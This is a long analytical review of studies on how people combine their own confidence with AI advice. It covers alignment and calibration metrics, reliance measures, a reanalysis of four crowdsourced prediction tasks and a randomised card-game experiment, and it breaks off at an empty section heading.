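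Corvelo Benz and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 data with four human bins and ten AI bins. The MAE rose from 0.298 to 0.673 for the census task and from 0.058 to 0.108 for the paintings, although the people and the AI were the same. The finer grid probably both uncovered real violations and added noise.

Requiring at least 30 predictions per cell offers less protection against noise than it seems to, because many people judged the same items. Each 2023 task had only about 32 items, or roughly four per AI bin. A cell may contain hundreds of predictions but only four outcomes, so changing one item's outcome could shift the cell's outcome frequency by around 25 percentage points.

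Noise in the reports of human confidence lowers the measured alignment error, whereas small samples raise it. If the doctor in the four-cell example enters the wrong level for one nodule in ten, the measured MAE falls from 0.4 to 0.32. With one wrong entry in five, it falls to 0.24, and if she chooses her level by tossing a coin, the violations disappear. A low alignment error may therefore reflect poor reports of human confidence rather than good alignment.

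People also use probability scales very differently. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. At the start, almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Some participants used the whole scale, while others kept to a few extreme values. If researchers pool people like these, the "very high" bin mixes the few cases where one person feels that sure with cases that another person rates that high out of habit. The resulting MAE may not describe any individual in the pool.

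### Accuracy, costs and ranking

The simplest measure of decision quality is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. It weights all mistakes equally. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 nodules like those in the four-cell example. One orders a biopsy only in the cells with malignancy rates of 80% and 70%. She is right 75% of the time, missing 125 cancers and ordering 125 needless biopsies. The other orders a biopsy unless both confidences are low. She is right 70% of the time, missing 25 cancers and ordering 275 needless biopsies.

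If missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, the first doctor's mistakes do as much harm as 625 needless biopsies and the second doctor's as much as 375. The second doctor therefore makes better decisions despite being less accurate. Average utility captures this difference, but to calculate it, someone has to decide how bad each mistake is.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez avoided that choice in 2023 by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible biopsy threshold, the curve plots the share of malignant nodules above the threshold against the share of benign nodules above it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the four-cell example, the AUC is 0.60 for the software and 0.55 for the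 doctor. For each of their tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the AUC of the AI's confidence, the person's initial confidence and the person's confidence after the advice.

The AUC measures how well people rank cases, not how well they decide. A doctor who halved all her probabilities would have the same AUC but might stop ordering biopsies. People's decisions sometimes depart from the probabilities they state. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* discusses an online experiment in which participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule linked the two answers, and participants did better at estimating probabilities than at deciding.

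Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to compare the assisted person with both the person alone and the AI alone. A human-AI team achieves complementarity only if it outperforms both. The German dermatologists described earlier did better with the classifier's advice than without it, but worse than the classifier alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

### Agreement with the AI

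Many studies measure how much people rely on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI on a continuous scale:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

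If a doctor's initial estimate is 30%, the software's estimate is 70% and her final estimate is 40%, the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

These measures don't involve the outcome, so they are the same whether the advice was good or bad. Simple agreement is even less informative. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may agree with the AI just because both had the same answer from the start, which could be wrong. They reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty of the studies used novices.

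*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reliance by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were correct. When the person was right at first and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. Cases where the two agreed from the start provide no evidence about reliance.

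Suppose a doctor and her software disagree about 100 nodules, and the software is right about 60 of them. If she switches to its answer in 50 cases, her switch fraction is 50%, but she could be right about anywhere from 10 to 90 nodules, depending on which cases she picks. A design that makes people follow the AI more often improves their decisions only if they follow it in the right cases, or if the AI is so much more accurate than they are that the choice of cases hardly matters.

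### Rational benchmarks

Judging reliance by the outcome is also too strict. If the software is right in 80% of disagreements of a certain kind, the doctor should follow it in all of them, although she will be wrong in 20%. Judging by the outcome would class that 20% as over-reliance, even though she didn't make a bad choice.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They calculate a baseline, the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. Their benchmark is the highest expected score from choosing between the two recommendations case by case. The difference is the most a team could gain by choosing this way.

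In the four-cell example, suppose the doctor recommends a biopsy when her confidence is high and the software recommends one at 60%. The baseline is the software's 60%. Reaching the benchmark means following whichever of them recommends a biopsy when they disagree, which is right 70% of the time.

This means following the software in half of the disagreements. A doctor who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would rely on the software as often as she should, but would be right only 57.5% of the time. A colleague who always followed the software would rely on it too much and still do better, at 60%. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman call the first doctor's shortfall discrimination loss, because she fails to distinguish the cases where the software is better from those where she is. They call her colleague's shortfall reliance loss, which comes from following the software too often or too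 rarely.

They applied this analysis to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The assisted participants beat both the AI and unassisted people but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it too often, but this explained little of the shortfall, most of which came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

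In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. Even a perfectly rational participant would have gained almost nothing by combining their own judgment with the AI's, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how well people combine the two.

The 70% accuracy in the four-cell example assumes that the doctor accepts one of the two recommendations. The best possible policy is right 75% of the time, and it rejects both recommendations when both confidences are high. A benchmark limited to the two recommendations would miss this difference of five percentage points, which is exactly the accuracy that a doctor with a monotone policy loses to misalignment.

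### The value of information

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, removes this restriction. It defines the value of a piece of information as the improvement in the best achievable score once a decision-maker has it. Without any information about individual nodules, the doctor in the four-cell example would be right 50% of the time. The software's confidence raises this to 60%, so it is worth 10 percentage points by itself. But it is worth 20 points to someone who already has the doctor's confidence, because it raises the best score from 55% to 75%.

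Researchers can use this additional value to find out why advice fails to help. If the value is small, the AI adds little to what the person already knows, and a better display won't change that. If the value is large but decisions hardly improve, people are using the information poorly.

Guo and colleagues found the latter in data from 5,524 people who tried to identify deepfakes (videos manipulated with AI). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's own answers contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their answers still contained only about 30%, so most of what the AI could have contributed was lost.

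They also looked at chest X-rays, using blood tests as the outcome. The predictions of five AI models and the radiologists' written reports each contained information the other lacked, so combining them could have helped. But no radiologist saw the predictions, so the analysis cannot show how much of that potential gain doctors would have achieved in practice.

To test whether people benefit from additional information, Guo and colleagues asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices with help from one of two AI models of nearly equal accuracy. The first model used two features of the houses that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, so its predictions could add more to human judgment. Overall, it reduced participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other model by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without any explanation, the other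 model did slightly better. The first model had a clear advantage only when the display highlighted the features that people had failed to use. It then reduced errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.31 for the other model.

### A comparison that isolates alignment

Comparing different tasks cannot establish that alignment improves decisions, because tasks also differ in difficulty and in the AI's accuracy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledged in 2023 that their data did not allow a comparison within one task. The ideal experiment would keep the task, the kind of people and the AI's accuracy the same and vary only the alignment.

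An experiment can change an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy constant. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes an experiment with a single classifier that was right 94% of the time. Participants saw its original cautious probabilities, a better calibrated version or only its yes-or-no answers. However, rescaling probabilities without changing their order changes calibration but not alignment, so an experiment on alignment has to change how the AI's confidence, the person's confidence and the outcomes occur together.

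Recalibrating within each level of human confidence does this, but it also makes the AI more accurate, raising its accuracy from 60% to 75% in the four-cell example. A doctor who always followed its advice would then make better decisions even if alignment had not made the two confidences easier to combine.

Besides accuracy, a fair test has to keep constant the best score that the two confidences allow together. Suppose the frequencies in the example were 35% and 55% in the top row and 45% and 65% in the bottom row. The doctor and the software would each be as accurate as before, the software would still be calibrated, and the two would be perfectly aligned. But the best possible decisions would be right only 60% of the time, while a doctor using a monotone policy in the original, misaligned example can be right 70% of the time. The misaligned software is more useful in this case because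 it adds more to what the doctor knows.

The 2025 card game comes close to meeting these conditions. The AI was equally accurate in the first three groups, and the best possible guess based on both the AI's and the player's confidence was about equally accurate across them. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw, which also affected how often the players' first guesses were right. They therefore analysed the final guesses separately by whether the first guess had been the better bet.

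## Recorded decisions from four tasks

The first data that researchers used to study alignment came from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on whether people use advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. The team published its records as the Human-AI Interactions dataset, which contains 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed part of the dataset in 2023 to test their theory on real decisions.

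### The tasks

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each experiment used one of four tasks, and each task had 32 items with two possible answers.

| Task | Question | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Which of two periods is this painting from? | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Cities | Which of two US cities is in this photograph? | 72.1% | 80.5% |
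| Sarcasm | Is this online comment sarcastic? | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| Census | Does this person earn at least $50,000 a year? | 70.4% | 73.4% |

The researchers wanted items that were hard enough for advice to be useful. The wrong option for a painting was always a neighbouring period, so a Romantic painting might be paired with "Baroque" but never with "Renaissance". They used photographs without major landmarks. In the Census task, participants saw a person's state, age, education, marital status, gender and race. Half of the 32 people earned $50,000 or more, and the researchers balanced the set so that neither race nor gender predicted income.

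Participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other. They then saw the advice marked on the same slider and answered again. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers or the advice had been right.

Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30% of their pay, and the scoring used to calculate it may have distorted the confidence values. Each item scored from −1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer to +1 for complete confidence in the right one. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer scores 0.4 on average by moving the slider all the way to that answer, but only 0.16 by setting it at 70%, so anyone who worked out the scoring had a reason to exaggerate. However, the instructions advised people who were unsure to set the slider to match their confidence, and many probably did.

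### Where the advice came from

The participants were crowdworkers, not the "real human experts" that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez mention in their abstract, and the advice did not come from a classifier. Vodrahalli and colleagues produced it by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants who had worked unaided. They showed this average unchanged half of the time. Otherwise they shifted it by a fifth of the slider's length, equally often towards the right answer and away from it. The shifts made the advice more varied and lowered its accuracy to roughly the 80% stated in the participants' instructions.

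All participants got the same advice, but half read that it came from an AI algorithm and the other half that it came from people. At the end of the experiment, the researchers told participants that no AI model had been involved. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez pooled the two groups because the labels were randomly assigned and did not affect the advice. About half of the "AI-assisted" decisions in the reanalysis therefore come from people who thought the advice came from other people.

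Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez do explain in an appendix that the "AI model" is a noisy average of human answers. They also note that their theory applies whether the adviser is a classifier or a person. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), by other researchers, uses the Art and Sarcasm records to simulate how people respond to advice, and still describes that advice as AI recommendations.

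The theory may apply to any adviser, but the evidence from these tasks depends on who gave the advice. The participants had no special information, unlike a doctor who knows the patient's history. Their advisers were similar people who had looked at the same paintings. Each participant was like a doctor who receives the average opinion of fifty colleagues who have seen the same scan. Such an average is usually better than any one colleague's opinion, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, and a fifty-first opinion adds little to it. The random shifts left participants some room to improve on the advice, because their own judgment could help correct a shifted average. But on the whole, participants could do well by simply adopting the advice, so these tasks are a poor place to look for teams that outperform their adviser.

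The original paper also includes an experiment with dermatologists and a real classifier, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not use.

### Alignment in each task

For the reanalysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept only participants from the US who had read that the advice was 80% accurate, which left 15,063 predictions from 471 people. Participants who lived in the UK or Asia, or who had read a different accuracy figure, had not done all four tasks. Including them would have mixed differences between tasks with differences between groups.

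To measure alignment, the researchers needed an outcome that both confidence values referred to, such as malignancy for the nodules. They used sarcasm for Sarcasm and the higher income for Census. Art and Cities have no natural outcome because the two options change from item to item, so the researchers picked one option at random for each item.

They then calculated the errors described in the previous section. The table lists the tasks from the best aligned to the worst. Its last column gives the largest calibration gap in any bin.

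| Task | MAE | EAE | ECE | Largest calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.00006 | 0.066 | 0.158 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.00045 | 0.084 | 0.186 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.0038 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.0090 | 0.109 | 0.270 |

Cities had one tiny violation. Multiplying each EAE by 216, the number of ordered pairs of cells, gives the sum of the violations, about 0.8 for Sarcasm and 1.9 for Census. No violation was larger than its task's MAE, so Sarcasm must have had at least four violations and Census at least seven.

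Ranking the tasks by alignment or by ECE gives the same order. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez remark that the two kinds of error "go hand in hand" in these data, although Census stands out less for its calibration than for its alignment. This complicates a test of their theory, because the best-aligned advice was also the best calibrated, and if people did well with it, either property could be the reason. All four ECE values are fairly close together. Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose experiment with uncalibrated advice used the same tasks, report an ECE of 0.074 for their unmodified advice and call it roughly calibrated.

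### How people responded

The theory assumes that people have monotone policies. To check this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how far people moved their sliders after the advice, for each combination of initial confidence and AI confidence. At every level of initial confidence, the average change rose steadily with the AI's confidence. People treated higher AI confidence as stronger evidence even in tasks where the outcome frequencies did not always rise with it.

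This supports the assumption, but almost any use of advice would produce the same pattern. For example, if people always moved a quarter of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, they would change their answer more when the adviser was more confident. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that a higher number was sometimes weaker evidence. The result describes how people use a new adviser, and a doctor who had followed up several hundred of her own cases might behave differently.

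The average changes also include many cases in which people did not move the slider at all. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted advice as used if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its length, the width of its knob. People used the advice in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and on whether they thought it came from an AI. Some of the other cases needed no change because the person and the adviser already agreed. The odds of using the advice fell by about 44% with each additional standard deviation of the person's initial confidence, and rose by about 24% with each additional standard deviation of the adviser's.

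Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as a two-step process in which people decide whether to use the advice and then how much to change their answer. Labeling the advice "AI" or "human" affected the first step but had no clear effect on the second. A person who often ignores advice can still have a monotone policy, but she will benefit less from a good adviser than she could.

### Results with and without advice

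The table gives the areas under the ROC curve that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated, as percentages. "AI" means the averaged human advice.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with advice | Person with advice compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% | +0.3 |
| Art | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Sarcasm | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% | −3.4 |
| Census | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% | −0.1 |

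People did better with advice than without it in all four tasks. They did better than the advice only in Cities, the best-aligned task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez see this as support for both of their main theorems. They believe misalignment limited how well people decided in Art, Sarcasm and Census (Theorem 3), and alignment made good decisions possible in Cities (Theorem 5).

But always adopting the advice is a monotone policy. Participants in the Art task who did so would have scored 86.7% instead of 82.0%, with no change in alignment. Misalignment therefore did not prevent people with monotone policies from matching the AI. Theorem 3 is about a different gap, between the best monotone policy and the best policy of any kind, and the 2023 paper reports neither policy's performance on the four tasks. The more likely reason people did worse than the advice is that they gave their own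 answers too much weight.

The result for Cities does little to confirm Theorem 5 either. The theorem establishes only that a good monotone policy exists, and people may not find it. Checking whether the participants did would mean comparing their 84.7% with the best score that the two confidences allowed, which could be anywhere above 84.7%.

### Four data points

The comparison might still be suggestive if people had come closer to the AI, or beaten it by more, in the better-aligned tasks. But with only four tasks, coincidences are likely. Even if alignment made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that people did best relative to the AI in the best-aligned task.

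The other three tasks do not fit the pattern. Census had by far the worst alignment, yet people with advice came within 0.1 points of the AI. In Art, which had the second-best alignment, they fell 4.7 points short of the AI, the largest shortfall in any task.

The AI's lead over unassisted people better predicts how far assisted people fell short of it. That lead was 14.0 points in Art, 7.4 in Sarcasm, 5.4 in Cities and 2.7 in Census. Assisted people fell well short of the AI in Art and Sarcasm, and roughly matched it in Cities and Census. If people generally move part of the way towards a better adviser, we would expect this pattern without assuming anything about alignment, because a larger initial gap leaves a larger remaining gap.

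Census probably combined poor alignment with a small lead because participants and advisers made many of the same mistakes. Accuracy averaged 70.4% across items, with a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if most participants were wrong about some of the people described. The advisers were similar to the participants, so they were probably wrong about many of the same people. Suppose a middle-aged man with a graduate degree earned less than $50,000. Participants and advisers would both tend to be confident that he earned more, so he would lower the frequency of high incomes in the cells where it should be highest. Several such people would produce alignment violations. They would also keep the advice from being much better than the participants' own answers, which made it easy to match.

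The alignment account fits the results better when they are measured by how much people gained from the advice. The gain was 9.3 points in Art, 5.7 in Cities, 4.0 in Sarcasm and 2.6 in Census, so the two better-aligned tasks had the larger gains. However, people can gain more from an adviser who is further ahead of them, and the adviser's lead was much larger in Art than in the other tasks. As a share of the adviser's lead, the gain was 106% in Cities, 96% in Census, 66% in Art and 54% in Sarcasm, so Census, which had the worst alignment, again ranks higher than the account predicts. People's final scores were highest in Sarcasm, which had the second-worst alignment.

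Cities counts as a success and Census as a failure because of results only 0.4 points apart, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give no margins of error for them. With 16 items of each kind, as in Sarcasm and Census, a standard formula gives an ROC area of 85% a standard error of about seven points if each item counts once. The error in the difference between two areas is smaller when both come from the same items, but a different set of 32 photographs or 32 people could easily have changed the sign of either result.

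### Whether the alignment errors are comparable

The alignment errors also depend on very few items. The random shifts help a little, because they can place an item in up to three bins, which raises the average from four items per bin to about a dozen. But most of these items are in the bin for only a quarter of the participants. A single item with an unexpected outcome can still move the frequency in a typical bin by about 12 percentage points, and by more in a sparsely filled one. One odd painting could easily cause an error as large as the MAE of 0.058 in Art. The error bars in the 2023 paper do not reflect this, because they are computed as if every prediction were a separate observation, even when a hundred people judged the same painting.

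Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez coded the outcome by meaning in Sarcasm and Census but at random in Art and Cities, and random coding can hide violations. In a simplified example that leaves out the participants' own confidence, an adviser rates many comments for sarcasm, with equal numbers at each of four confidence levels.

| Adviser's confidence | Share sarcastic | Share with the outcome after random coding |
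|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 82.5% |

The middle column contains a violation of 0.1 because sarcasm is more common among the comments rated 10% than among those rated 30%, perhaps because some of the driest sarcasm fools almost everyone. Random coding makes "sincere" the outcome for half of the comments, so in that half, a 10% rating for sarcasm becomes a 90% rating for the outcome. The 90% level then combines the adviser's confident "sarcastic" ratings, which were right 95% of the time, with its confident "sincere" ratings, which were right 70% of the time, for an average of 82.5%. The same mixing happens at the other levels, and the violation disappears.

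Random coding does not remove every violation. The error would remain if the adviser's most confident answers were less reliable than its moderately confident ones in both directions. With only 32 items, an unlucky draw of which option counts as the outcome for each item could also create a violation. But the two tasks with random coding had the lowest alignment errors, perhaps partly because of the coding. A fairer comparison would code the outcome at random in all four tasks, repeat this many times and average the errors.

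In their 2026 reanalysis with more bins, Corvelo Benz and colleagues again coded Art and Cities at random. The tasks kept the same order by MAE, but the gaps between them changed. The error for Sarcasm fell from 0.224 to 0.130 while the errors for the other three tasks rose, leaving Art and Sarcasm almost level.

Census is thus the only task that clearly stands apart in both analyses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that in the other three tasks, the outcome became more frequent as AI confidence rose, at most levels of human confidence. This was not the case in Census, where the advice was often in the wrong order even for participants who had started out equally confident. That counts as misalignment under the formal definition, but much of it may reflect bad advice, because the Census advice was the least accurate of the four and had the lowest ROC area. Theorem 3 shows that an adviser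 can also be misaligned when it ranks the cases well, and we learn little from Census about how people cope with such an adviser.

### Differences within a task

Comparing people who did the same task would avoid many of these problems. The dataset contains one randomised comparison of this kind, between participants who thought the advice came from an AI and those who thought it came from people. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that in the Art task, advice labelled "AI" raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and advice labelled "human" raised it by 7.1. The gains were 6.2 and 3.7 points in Cities, and 3.5 and 2.4 in Census. In Sarcasm both groups gained 3.3 points, although participants there expected people to do better than an AI and used advice labelled "human" more often.

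The researchers assigned the labels at random and gave both groups the same advice, so alignment should have been about the same in each group. Yet the label changed the benefit of advice in Art by 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy and ROC area are different measures, but this effect is not small compared with the differences between tasks that the reanalysis is meant to explain. Participants' opinions of an adviser also varied from task to task, so they could also account for those differences.

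Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledged that they had not shown a gain from alignment within a fixed task, and asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution until someone ran an experiment. When they reported their own experiment in 2025, they described the earlier work as showing only that alignment limits the highest utility one can expect. That limit comes from the theorems, and the data from the four tasks add little to it.

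## A randomised experiment that varied alignment

In 2025, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez published an experiment in *Scientific Reports* that followed up on their earlier data. They recruited 703 people through Prolific to play an online card game with advice from an AI. They collected only calibration data from 302 players and randomly assigned the other 401 to four groups, which differed in how closely the AI's confidence was aligned with the players'.

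### The game

In each round, the game picks one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the player guesses its colour. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, states a confidence from 0 to 100 that the picked card is red, and makes a first guess. The screen then shows the AI's confidence that the card is red, for example 69%, and the player can revise both answers. The player then sees the card and wins a point if the final guess was right or loses one if it was wrong. Each point adds £0.12 to the player's pay, and a full game has 24 rounds.

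The AI's confidence had twelve possible values, from 1/13 to 12/13. For each value, the researchers used two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the AI's confidence implied and one with fewer, by the same amount. A confidence of 9/13, or 69%, implies 45 red cards. If the difference were eight cards, one pile would have 53 reds and the other 37. (The eight-card difference is our assumption, and we use it in all the examples below.)

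Each player got each of the 24 kinds of pile once, so at every level of AI confidence, the average share of red cards exactly matched the AI's stated confidence. The AI was therefore calibrated by design. A player who always bet on the colour the AI favoured would win 73% of rounds on average.

Because the researchers know the true share of red cards in every pile, they can tell a bad guess from an unlucky one.

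### Changing alignment with the visible cards

Three groups played with this same AI, and the researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards the players saw. In the unbiased group, the game drew these cards fairly. In the other two groups, each card of one colour was four times as likely to be drawn next as each card of the other colour.

In the "towards" group, the bias moved the share of reds among the visible cards towards the AI's confidence. If the pile had more reds than the AI's confidence implied, the game was biased towards showing black cards, and if it had fewer, towards showing reds. In the "away" group, the bias was reversed. The table shows how many red cards a player would typically see when the AI's confidence was 69%.

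| Group | Pile with 53 reds (82%) | Pile with 37 reds (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 13 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Unbiased | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Away | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |

In every group, players' initial confidence was centred on the percentage of reds they saw. In the towards group, a player would therefore be more confident of red with the 57% pile than with the 82% pile, although the AI's confidence was 69% for both. This is an alignment violation of 0.25. In the other two groups, the player's confidence rises with the true share of reds, as alignment requires.

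The fourth group saw the same cards as the towards group, but with a different AI. The researchers had recalibrated its confidence within each level of human confidence, using the data from the 302 extra players. We will call this the recalibrated group. The researchers measured these alignment errors:

| Group | MAE | EAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.00030 |
| Away | 0.10 | 0.00065 |
| Recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 |
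| Towards | 0.20 | 0.00693 |

The manipulation worked. The EAE in the towards group was more than twenty times that in the unbiased group. Recalibration reduced it by about two thirds. (The preprint's text says "by a third", but its own figures show a fall to a third.)

### Conditional matching rates

Because the visible cards also affected how often first guesses were right, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not simply compare how many rounds each group won. They compared each guess with the better bet, which is the colour of most cards in the pile, and calculated two conditional matching rates:

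θ₀ = share of final guesses that match the better bet, when the first guess did not

θ₁ = share of final guesses that match the better bet, when the first guess did

We call a first guess right if it was the better bet and wrong if it was the worse one, even if the worse bet would have won. Suppose a player's first guess is wrong in 6 of the 24 rounds, and the player switches in 3 of them. Then θ₀ is 0.5. If the player keeps 17 of the 18 right first guesses, θ₁ is 0.94. A high θ₀ means that players often corrected wrong guesses after seeing the AI's confidence, and a high θ₁ means that they rarely abandoned right ones.

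Both rates give every pile equal weight. Switching to the better bet raises the chance of winning from 43% to 57% in a pile with 37 reds and 28 blacks, and from 8% to 92% in a pile with 60 reds. Most wrong first guesses occur in fairly even piles, where switching helps least.

### Results

The table shows how much higher each rate was than in the towards group, which had the worst alignment. The figures in brackets are evidence ratios.

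| Group | First guess wrong (θ₀) | First guess right (θ₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Away | +0.16 (infinite) | −0.01 (0.05) |
| Unbiased | +0.15 (infinite) | −0.02 (0.01) |
| Recalibrated | +0.02 (2.59) | +0.02 (113.94) |

*Non-Linear Hypothesis Testing*, from the documentation for the researchers' statistical software, brms, defines the evidence ratio for such a test as the probability that the first rate is higher divided by the probability that it is lower. A ratio of 2.59 means a 72% probability that it is higher and a 28% probability that it is lower, which is weak evidence. An infinite ratio means the first rate was higher in every simulated draw. The ratio measures how sure we can be of the direction of a difference, so a tiny difference can have a very high ratio. For example, the recalibrated AI's ratio of 113.94 is for an improvement of two percentage points.

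Players in the two better-aligned groups were thus much more likely to correct a wrong first guess, but also slightly more likely to abandon a correct one. The evidence for the second effect is fairly strong, at about 20 to 1 in the away group and 100 to 1 in the unbiased group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that the better-aligned AI was more helpful in correcting mistakes but "slightly more harmful" when players had started out right.

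The net benefit depends on how often first guesses were wrong. If they were wrong in one round in five in every group, then compared with the towards group, the away group would make the better bet in about 2.4 more rounds per hundred and the unbiased group in about 1.4 more. The effect on winnings would be smaller still, because the better bet often loses and the worse one often wins.

Some details of the analysis make the evidence ratios look stronger than they are. The researchers prepared only 20 sets of cards per group, and four to six people played each set. Their statistical model allowed for differences between players but not between sets. They also excluded players who gave unusual answers to attention checks, which left 340 of the 401. This removed 17 of 102 people from the towards group but only 9 of 100 from the recalibrated group. That imbalance could hardly produce a difference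 of 0.15, but it might matter for one of 0.02.

### Where the first guess was wrong

Because the researchers assigned players at random, something about the groups must have caused the large differences in θ₀, but it need not have been alignment. The AI was the same in the first three groups, and the experiment changed what the players knew. It also changed which mistakes they made, and therefore how good the AI's advice was in the rounds used to calculate θ₀.

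If a player in the away group sees mostly black cards from a mostly red pile, either the draw was unlucky or the game favoured black cards. In this group, the game favours black only when the AI's confidence in red is higher than the true share, so the AI favours red more strongly than the pile justifies. In the earlier example, the player sees 6 reds out of 21 and guesses black, then learns that the AI's confidence in red is 69%, which is correct advice and hard to overlook.

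In the towards group, the game favours black cards when the AI's confidence in red is lower than the true share. A player who sees mostly black cards from a mostly red pile therefore gets advice that is either too weak or wrong. For example, the AI's confidence in red might be 54% for both a pile with 43 reds and a pile with 27. The player typically sees 8 reds from the first pile and guesses black, and the AI's 54% gives little reason to switch. The player typically sees 14 reds from the second pile and guesses red. The AI's confidence also supports red, but most of the cards in that pile are black.

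We can use our eight-card difference to make a rough count over all 24 piles. In the towards group, the visible cards would typically mislead players in about seven piles, and the AI would favour the same wrong colour in four of them. In the away group, the cards would mislead players in about five piles, and the AI would favour the right colour in all five, with at least 69% confidence. Players who gave the AI's advice the same modest weight in both groups would therefore correct far more mistakes in the away group. That would make the observed difference of 0.16 unsurprising, even if aligned confidence values are no easier to combine.

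The unbiased group fits too. Players there made wrong first guesses mainly because of bad luck in the draw, which had nothing to do with the AI. With an eight-card difference, the AI favoured the better bet in 20 of the 24 piles, so it could usually correct such a mistake unless the pile was close to even.

Conditional matching rates, which were meant to make the groups comparable, adjust for the number of wrong first guesses but not for the kind of round in which they occurred. Random assignment makes the groups of players alike, but comparing only the rounds with a wrong first guess undoes part of that benefit, because the cards determined which rounds those were.

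Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez observed that players and the AI disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups, and took this as a sign that these players had more potential to learn a better guess. A simpler reading is that advice can change a guess only if the two differ. In the towards group, the visible cards often favoured the same colour as the AI, so the advice gave players less new information when they were wrong.

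*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* treats the benefit of advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using it badly. One source of loss is correlation neglect, where people treat advice as independent evidence although it overlaps with what they already know. A player in the towards group who sees 14 reds and then an AI confidence of 54% may feel that a second source has confirmed the guess, but the two sources were not independent because the bias in the cards depended on the AI's confidence.

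Misalignment and shared mistakes are different in principle. A person and an AI can be perfectly aligned and still make the same mistakes, for instance if they always have identical confidence. In this game, however, the same bias causes both the alignment violations and the shared mistakes, so the experiment can't produce one without the other. A defender of the alignment account could therefore argue that shared mistakes are what misalignment looks like in practice. But Zhang and colleagues' account of error boundaries, described earlier, would predict the same result without reference to alignment.

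### The ceiling on performance

The accuracy of the best monotone policy barely differed between groups because of how the game was designed. Always following the AI is a monotone policy, and it wins 73% of rounds whether or not the players' confidence is aligned with the AI's. With an eight-card difference, a player who knew the exact contents of every pile would win about 75%. Misalignment could therefore lower the best monotone policy's accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

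The experiment is a poor test of Theorem 3 because players in every group could come close to the best decisions by ignoring their own cards. The 2023 theorems concern only the best achievable result, not how well players used the advice.

The matching rates are also based on a stricter standard than the theory's. A guess counts as a match only if it agrees with the true majority in the pile. Neither confidence value reveals that majority, so a player could make the best possible use of both and still guess wrong.

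### The recalibrated AI

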